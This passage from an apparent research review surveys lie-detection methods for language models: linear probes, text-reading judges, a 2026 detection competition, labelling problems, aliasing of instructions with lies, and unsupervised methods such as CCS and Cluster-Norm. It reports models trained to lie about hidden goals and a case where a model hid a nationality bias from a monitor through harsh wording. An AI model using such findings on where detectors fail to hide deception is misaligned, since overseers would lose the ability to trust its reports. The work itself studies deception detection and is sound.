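| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
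|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read both the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on the trained lies, although the selection of cases favoured it.

Apollo's probe has an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy is near chance because of its threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary chat responses, and most of the lies apparently scored below it. A detector that flags 5 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks the responses below the threshold. An auditor with some labelled examples from the model could choose a better threshold, but an auditor who suspects a hidden goal usually has no such examples.

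The drop could come from the training or from the subject of the lies. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the Gender Secret instructions in a prompt, without any training. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were still at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so evidently neither method detects this type of lie, with or without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training does seem to have caused its drop.

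Cooney and colleagues also tested the detectors on lies that 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, were instructed to tell. All four methods worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is good evidence that probes don't generally fail on capable models, though only for lies that a prompt requests. Nobody has repeated the comparison across models using lies they were trained to tell, on which the detectors did much worse.

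They distinguish two uses for lie detectors. One is as part of a larger set of auditing tools, where even a moderate signal helps. The other is to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", which they consider well out of reach. A rough calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose an auditor gives a 20 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it, and a detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector is right 91 percent of the time about lies and honest answers alike, the chance falls to

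$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.09}{0.2 \times 0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.91} = 2.4\%.$$

At 65 percent it falls only to 12 percent. The higher figure comes from instructed lies about trivia. It was the best result on GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models tested, for a detector that doesn't read the model's reasoning. The lower figure is the best such result on trained lies, which resemble a hidden goal much more closely.

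Even the 13 models may be too easy a test. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need some other way to detect the lie. The benchmark can therefore include only lies that at least one method can already detect, which leaves out any model that hides its belief everywhere.

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs' public competition *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) tested lie detectors from many independent teams. It offered $50,000 in prizes for detectors that work across different lies and models. Kretschmar and Laurito led the scientific side. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which lets researchers work remotely with the internals of large models, supplied the infrastructure. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and Amazon Web Services supported the competition.

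Nine separate teams prepared the datasets, and the organisers adopted the definition of lying from *Liars' Bench*. They planned to rank the detectors by average AUROC on test data that the competitors could not see. Competitors could measure their progress on two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

The lies came from Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, which have 27 to 120 billion parameters, and from versions of these models that had been trained further. Some versions lied tersely and others theatrically, such as by claiming that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta". In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and had to process 400 responses within 30 minutes.

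Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month and later published a detailed account. The table gives average AUROCs over the three model families.

| Method | Access | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: language model reads the text | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Baseline: unrelated questions | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
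| Baseline: probe averaged over the response | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Baseline: probe on a follow-up question | White-box | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Baseline: "did you lie?" probe | White-box | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The best baseline probe scored well below the baseline that used only the text. The probe's average also combines very different scores across models. On Iris, it scored 0.950 with Qwen but 0.475 with Nemotron, slightly worse than guessing.

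EleutherAI complained that Iris was nearly solved from the start, since the text-reading baseline already had an AUROC of 0.961 on it. The same baseline was close to chance on Notus, so almost all of the team's improvement came from that set. The criticism is fair, and Notus is the more informative test. But the baseline's balanced accuracy on Iris was only 0.821, so the teams could still improve its threshold.

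The team's black-box method has the trusted model work in three steps. The trusted model first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out the persona and the hedging. Finally, it judges twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the two options in reverse order the second time, which cancels any preference for the option listed first.

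Much of this is fact-checking. It works as lie detection because the models in the competition normally know the relevant facts, so a false statement is probably a lie. EleutherAI itself asks how far the method counts as lie detection.

These are validation scores and are probably somewhat too high. Teams could submit a new version every half hour, and EleutherAI tried around 290 detector variants in a month, which makes it easy to choose methods that suit the two sets by luck. To guard against this, the team assembled 28 other collections of lies and honest answers and checked its methods on them. On the last day, SAIN, a team from Groningen, overtook EleutherAI with about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. EleutherAI published its account before the organisers announced the results on the hidden test data, so the final ranking may differ.

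### What has access to internals added so far?

In the competition, using model internals raised AUROC by about 0.02 for both leading teams. EleutherAI's average gain was 0.019, and with Nemotron on Notus its white-box detector did slightly worse than its black-box one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had measured gains of a similar size. The advantage was larger in balanced accuracy (0.890 with internals, 0.832 without), so internals may have helped more with setting the threshold for calling a response a lie than with ranking the responses.

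Only part of that gain came from activations. EleutherAI's white-box detector made two additions to its black-box detector. The main addition was a prompt in which an auditor showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were someone else's and asked whether the reply was accurate and honest. The detector then measured how much more probable "no" was than "yes". This uses output probabilities, which a black-box detector could estimate by asking the question many times. The other addition was a linear probe on activations, but the team used it only when the conversation involved software tools and the trusted model had found no factual claim to check. The team's other probes had too often fallen to chance or below on new data.

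Cooney and colleagues found a clearer benefit when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy on instructed lies for five of their models. The judge saw everything except the instructions to lie.

| Suspect model | Written reasoning | Apollo's probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
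| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The judge beat both probes when it could read the model's reasoning. When it couldn't, it scored close to chance on Llama and Gemma 2, far behind Apollo's probe. A wrong answer to a trivia question looks the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. The judge also counted a response as a lie only at near certainty, so a lower threshold might have improved its score. Even so, the gap of up to 0.31 between the probe and the judge is much larger than any in the competition, which suggests that probes would matter more if models stopped revealing their plans in writing.

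*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2026) argues that methods limited to the text have structural weaknesses and that internal representations are the more promising path. Benchmark scores don't yet support this, but the benchmarks contain mostly lies about facts that another model can check from memory.

EleutherAI measured how much a text-reading judge gains from that shared knowledge. The team selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time. The team paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Three judges from different model families still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

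The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma was likely to know. Whether a judge knew the right answer to the question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions on which the judge's own knowledge was the same, the team found no reliable remaining difference. Judges also performed at chance when a model denied something about itself, where no outside fact could help them.

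A judge of this kind is therefore least useful when the suspect model has information that the judge lacks, the situation the SmartVault was meant to illustrate. Activations might help in that situation, but few benchmark cases test it. EleutherAI suspects that current labelling methods make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to build a dataset of lies that only a model's internals could expose.

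## Do supervised detectors also latch onto the wrong feature?

CCS tended to find whatever feature stood out in the activations, whereas a probe trained on labelled examples can learn any feature that matches the labels, including one the researchers did not intend. A deception probe can therefore go wrong if some of the examples labelled "deceptive" are not actually deceptive, or if deception in the training data always comes with something easier to detect, such as an instruction to lie.

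### Are the labelled examples deceptive?

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception was a lack of examples that anyone could label with confidence. A detector that works on simpler lies might also work on a model that plans to mislead its developers, but nobody can check without such examples.

Part of the difficulty is telling planned deception from reflex or habit. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds with its body shape, which it cannot control. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps only because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes.

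In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed this. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. If a researcher labelled these summaries "deceptive" and trained a probe on them, the probe might learn to recognise harsh wording instead of deception.

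Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts the answer as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction.

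Smith and colleagues showed four Google models prompts from MASK and prompts collected from real users, and asked whether they would expect to see each in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. That question could itself make a model suspicious, so they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job. It often named AI safety or machine-learning researchers for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. Both results suggest that Gemini can recognise the MASK scenarios as artificial, but not that it did so while answering them.

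Sometimes a model follows an instruction in a way that resembles a lie. An early version of *Liars' Bench* told the model that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was combining a refusal with the demand for one letter, but they say it may have been trying to deceive the user and done so badly.

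The experiment in which the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen raises a different problem, because a benchmark may label a sincere claim as a lie. The sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made a model drop a MASK character and identify itself as Gemini again. It had the same effect after "Pretend you are Qwen", but not after the plain statement that the model was Qwen. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the plain statement had changed the model's belief. A benchmark that compares answers across contexts would still label the claim to be Qwen a lie in both cases.

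The labels can also miss deception. In another MASK scenario, a churchgoer asks whether the staff know about any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, but made up the detail that the rodents were only in areas away from the sanctuary. The benchmark checks only whether the staff know about the rodents, so it labeled the answer honest.

Smith and colleagues trace these problems to a difference between models and animals. An animal's wants are fairly easy to guess, and an observer who knows them can often infer the animal's beliefs from its behaviour. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, its only actions are more statements, so no separate behaviour shows which of two contradictory statements it believes.

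### Workarounds and a reply

They considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false and ignore intent. That makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They could also label examples using the model's written reasoning, which is often unambiguous in current models. Every example of deception would then contain an explicit plan, so a probe might learn to detect the plan's wording and miss a model that deceived without writing out a plan.

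Training a false belief into a model doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because researchers have to check that the model has adopted the belief. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the training sometimes failed, especially for implausible beliefs. They are more hopeful about agents that cheat on real tasks, since an agent's actions can contradict its words, but such behaviour has many possible explanations. Smith and colleagues don't deny that detectors trained on simple lies might generalise, but a company would need evidence that they do before delaying a product because of an alarm.

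One of their proposals needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players would compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one would have a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time, so any advantage measures how useful the detector is. The game would need to be designed carefully, because in Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity, a detector could succeed just by recognising who is a werewolf rather than detecting lies.

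Sam Marks, a co-author of *Liars' Bench*, recommended the paper and agreed with its reasons for why progress had been slow. He was still optimistic because he thought looking for statements a model believes to be false was a good workaround. He argued that, for many factual claims, researchers can measure whether a model believes them and should be able to detect when it says the opposite. He added that his own team had at first got this wrong in a paper and had corrected it after Smith's team criticized it. He planned to continue because he considered the problem very important.

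Marks's reply is persuasive about ordinary facts, but it shifts the goal from detecting deception to detecting known falsehoods. A detector of known falsehoods would miss deception that uses true statements, and it would flag an actor's false lines. One commenter questioned whether the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver makes sense for a system that can take on almost any character. The commenter thought the important question for safety was whether the model would stop playing the part once the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating a real emergency.

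### How well do detectors transfer to new lies?

A detector can also fail when its labels are correct, if it learns only the kind of lie in its training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, better than the early failures with negation would suggest.

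The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again after adding a short biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. Smith and colleagues' objection could apply to some of these labels, because a model that defers to an expert may have changed its belief.

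The probes did equally badly when the user expected falsehoods. In this test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against the instruction. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only whether the statement met the user's expectations would score close to 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither cleanly. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it had apparently learned in part to flag true statements.

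Chat training may have made sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement may miss the general ones. But a probe can do well on every dataset without finding a shared feature. Suppose a probe reads two numbers, and factual truth appears only in the first and honesty towards the user only in the second. The probe could detect both by combining the two numbers, even though neither number tracks both.

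| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Honest reply to the user | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Sycophantic reply | (0, −1) | −1 |

The weights (1, 1) classify all four correctly, although the two kinds of truth have nothing in common. A probe trained only on facts would use (1, 0) and give both replies a score of 0. Ying and colleagues mention this kind of combination as a possible explanation for another result. When they added the directions to Llama 3.1 8B's computation, most of the narrow ones slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly weakened it. If the general direction is only a sum of narrow ones, it does not help detect a kind of lie that was missing from the training data.

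More complicated probes don't seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared several linear and non-linear designs at two depths of Mistral Small 24B. In one part of the benchmark, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. On this part, five designs trained on other data scored between 0.12 and 0.19, far below chance, while a probe trained on half of these responses and tested on the rest scored at least 0.94. The activations evidently differed between the lies and the honest replies, but probes trained on other lies did not learn which difference to use.

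In August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues reported a similar failure with a different kind of detector. They trained Gemma 3 models, rather than a probe, to read a conversation and answer A or B to a question such as "Did you lie?" Earlier detectors may have failed because researchers trained them on lies written by someone other than the model. Hopkins and colleagues therefore collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to make the models lie on their own.

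They trained a model on half the types of lie and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. Longer training did not close the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training.

When detectors did transfer, it seemed to be between superficially similar kinds of deception. A detector trained on cases where the model falsely claimed it couldn't do a task with text characters also recognised deliberate mistakes at chess, where the model again pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

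Hopkins and colleagues take two of their explanations from Smith's team: some of the "lies" may have been reflexes, and some of the prompts may have changed the model's belief. Their own review of the labels supports the first explanation. In the group where the model judged a message differently after learning that the message was its own, 46 percent of the labels were unstable.

They add that a model may not know why it gave an answer. In one setting, examples taught the model that a star marks the correct option, and the researchers then put the star next to a wrong one. The model chose the starred option and gave a scientific justification that didn't mention the star. If the part of the computation that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding one, and training can't teach it to report a lie. The scores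 on new types therefore reflect problems with the labels as well as with the detectors.

### Which features do the probes follow?

These results show that detectors fail, but they don't show what the detectors learned instead. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested for particular features using 8,916 answers they collected from three models. Half the answers came from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. Most existing probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

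But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by putting both true and false answers after an instruction to play the same character. They then built three tests in which a feature that usually accompanies truth appeared with falsehood instead.

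One test used worked examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made the wrong answer the more likely text. Another described a character who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but might not say so. In the compliance test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

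| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Apollo, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
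| Cundy and Gleave's training data | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A detector of strategic deception arguably should ignore a model that is playing a role, but Apollo's first probe did not do so consistently. It flagged the characters' answers when the instructions differed and scored below chance when they were the same, so it was apparently responding to the instruction.

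In the compliance column, every existing probe in the table ranked "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)" most of the time. Chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions in the same training, and in most test data a true answer also follows the instructions. Compliance thus misled supervised probes roughly as the word "Banana" misled CCS, though nobody introduced it deliberately.

To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe in the last row on simple true and false statements and their negations, and added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. These questions make up a third of the training data. If truth and compliance agree everywhere else, compliance matches the label in only two thirds of the examples. By the formula given earlier, a probe that uses only compliance then cannot reduce its loss below 0.64. A probe that always answers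 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so compliance barely helps the probe predict the label.

Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those features. The score of 0.976 when both answers followed the same instruction is better evidence, although a character's instruction also calls for a false answer, much as the added questions did. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction.

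### "The model lied" and "the instruction asked for a lie"

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls two properties perfectly aliased when they agree on every training example. The labels then cannot determine which of the two a probe has learned. In deception research, the obvious pair is whether the model lied and whether it was told to lie.

The table is based on lying rates that Jayabahu measured in a simple game, scaled to 1,000 answers per model, with 500 after each of the two instructions.

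| Instruction | The model lied | The model told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Gemma 500, Llama 344 | Gemma 0, Llama 156 |
| Be honest | Gemma 0, Llama 59 | Gemma 500, Llama 441 |

Gemma 2 9B always obeyed, so two of its four cells are empty. A probe trained to detect Gemma's lies would receive exactly the same labels as one trained to detect the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B disobeyed in 215 cases, and only those cases can separate the two properties. If $d_h$ is the rate of lying after the honest instruction and $d_d$ the rate after the deceptive one, the two properties agree on a share

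$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of the answers. That is 1 for Gemma and 0.785 for Llama. Researchers can calculate it without training a probe, and the closer it is to 1, the less a high score reveals about lying.

In Apollo's instruction-based training data, where the same true sentence follows both instructions, every example belongs in the right-hand column. Jayabahu tried a similar design with inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of at least 0.989 when the test examples resembled the training data and between 0.66 and 0.95 when the questions and wording were new.

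Aliasing can also make a model appear to have hidden the truth. In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are the same. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma with rewards until it deceived the rival every time, then trained a truth probe on the ally conversations. The probe's AUROC on the rival conversations was 0.006.

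With rivals, the true value could still be recovered from the model's activations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation did so with an AUROC of 1.000. The earlier probe's AUROC of 0.006 as a detector of the truth therefore does not show that the model had suppressed the truth. The answer the game calls for with rivals is always the opposite of the true value, so any score that has an AUROC of $a$ for one has exactly $1 - a$ for the other. On the same activations, the earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the required answer.

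Ordinary validation would not have revealed the ambiguity. In another experiment, two probes for Llama both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same set of rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Mixed training solves the problem in this game, but it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a company that suspects an undetected deception won't have. Jayabahu's mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe might only be reading a copy of it. Simple copying is less likely given a version where an instructed Gemma had to work out the value, in which the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers.

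### How far have the remedies helped?

Each of these failures suggests a way to build better probes. Natarajan and colleagues propose training a separate probe for each kind of deception instead of one universal detector. They trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5 percent. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result fits Jayabahu's argument equally well, because the instructions determine the labels in this kind of training.

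For the targeted probes, Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery. On ten test datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. When they picked the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797. On the scenarios where the standard probe scored 0.374, a probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

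Picking the best probe after seeing the results overstates how well the method works, because the best of many probes will do well partly by luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking the probes again on the other half. The same probe came first 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

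They also tested whether knowing the kind of deception in advance helps. On artificial datasets for the 16 kinds, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases and was among the best three in eight. But they had produced each dataset by instructing the model either to commit that kind of deception or not to, so a matching probe could have succeeded by recognising a similar instruction in different words.

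In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove misleading features before training the probe. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which these varied most. They then had a language model describe the contrast between the examples at the two extremes of each direction and estimate how likely that contrast was to carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 directions that received the highest rating in each of two rounds and trained a probe on those alone.

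The table compares both remedies with the best result the researchers got by using test labels, which would be unavailable in real use, to choose probes or directions.

| Method and test | Standard probe | Chosen without the test labels | Chosen with the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, mean of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Yoo and Skapars, report on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
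| Yoo and Skapars, sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The improvement on insider trading is large, and using descriptions to reject superficial features is a sensible idea. But role-play and insider trading may be fairly similar, since Apollo's trading scenario is itself a role-play. Deliberate underperformance is less similar to role-play, and there the method recovered only a quarter of the possible gain. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one source of training data. They also found that the directions the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

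Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to detect lies without using labelled lies. They asked a model to play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference as a "persona" direction. They extended an earlier set of characters with some who pretend not to know things. On three of four models, this direction at the middle layer ranked lies in *Liars' Bench* better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. On Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did as well as the persona direction once the researchers excluded the hardest dataset.

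In that dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Almost all of Llama's lies there contain such a denial, while many of its honest replies don't, so just checking the text for a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. This may also explain some of the high score that Moustafa and colleagues obtained by training on the same kind of lie. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, none of the persona directions for Llama did better at the middle layer than random directions could.

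For such cases they built a separate "knowledge" direction. They chose 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. Because the reply was always the same, the direction could not depend on its wording. It distinguished lies from honest denials in the same words on two models, did so only by a small margin on a third, and failed on the fourth. The method comes close to the original aim of detecting what a model knows regardless of what it writes, but the two sets of questions also differed in topic and style, and a classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95 percent of the time.

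A detector that combined the two directions ranked lies better than a standard probe at the same depth on all four models, although both were close to chance on Qwen. At thresholds that flagged 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. In the *Aletheia's Quest* competition, their combined detector would have finished 16th of 30, behind a supervised probe. The winner of the white-box track on the hidden data based its score on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

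## What became of the unsupervised methods?

Most research on truth in activations moved to labelled data, but a few groups kept working without labels. Some tried to repair contrast-consistent search (CCS). Others, including Burns, stopped using probes and had a language model produce its own labels for a dataset, then used those labels to train or prompt the whole model.

### Adding another property of truth

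EleutherAI began a follow-up to CCS in spring 2023. Its method, VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance), starts from principal component analysis of contrast pairs and also uses the fact that rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true. This property can distinguish a truth probe from one that responds to a particular wording, but not from one that tracks what most people believe, because people who accept a statement usually accept its paraphrases too.

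For a given direction, let $u$ and $v$ be the average scores of all the "Yes" and "No" wordings of a question, and let $s$ measure how much the scores vary between wordings of the same text. VINC finds the direction that maximises

$$\alpha\,[\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v)] - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, v) - \beta s,$$

where the researcher chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If $\beta$ is zero and the other two are equal, this is the variance of $u - v$, which principal component analysis already maximises. The problem has an exact solution, so VINC doesn't depend on a random starting point as CCS does. A later version, VINC-S, adds a term for labelled examples.

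EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models that answer wrongly for Bob. On Bob's hard questions, the best settings had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for a labelled difference in means and 0.611 for the principal component. The team picked those settings after seeing the results, so even this small advantage is doubtful, and it called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". The term for negation, the rule CCS is based on, lowered the average. The variance term helped, although the team had thought it unprincipled. These effects fit Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion about salience.

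The project's software lasted longer. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that trains CCS, VINC and labelled probes on the same data. The paper went to a software journal in December 2023, the month Farquhar and colleagues' critique appeared, and came out in October 2025. The published version cites that critique and presents the package partly as a testbed for comparing unsupervised probes with labelled ones.

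### Removing distractions before the search

In July 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed Cluster-Norm, which is meant to remove distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed" before the search begins. It first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. This largely cancels the label and the truth value, which differ between the two halves, but keeps the distracting word, which they share. The method then groups similar averages into clusters and, within each cluster, normalises the activations for the "positive" and "negative" texts separately.

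The earlier example shows why this works if we add a fourth number, for truth, after the numbers for the label, the added word and their exclusive-or. The table shows only texts that end in "positive".

| Review and added word | Activation | Normalised together | Normalised within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, Banana | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Unfavourable, Banana | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |
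| Favourable, Shed | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Unfavourable, Shed | (1, −1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |

Within the "Banana" cluster, the exclusive-or has the same value for every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. Truth remains because it varies within the cluster, but only if the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If both kinds of review are equally common, a random cluster of five has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only one kind, and normalisation would then remove truth as well.

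With Mistral-7B, Cluster-Norm made a large difference to the percentage of correct answers in three of the four cases where the researchers had added a distraction.

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Principal component | Principal component with Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion added | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| No special instructions | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
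| Instructions to read literally | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 |

Cluster-Norm did not reduce the effect of changing the instructions, because there was no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Canavan and colleagues later tested it on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added, and found no appreciable improvement over ordinary normalisation. They don't explain why, but Cluster-Norm can help only if the pairs group by the distraction, and mathematics problems may group more naturally by something else.

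### Measuring consistency instead of improving it

A version of CCS published at AAAI, a leading AI conference, had a more modest aim. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to check whether a model's internal representations treat opposite statements consistently. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", and followed each with "Yes" and "No". They trained an ordinary CCS probe on these texts and computed a contradiction index,

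$$CI = p_s^+\, p_h^+ + p_s^-\, p_h^-,$$

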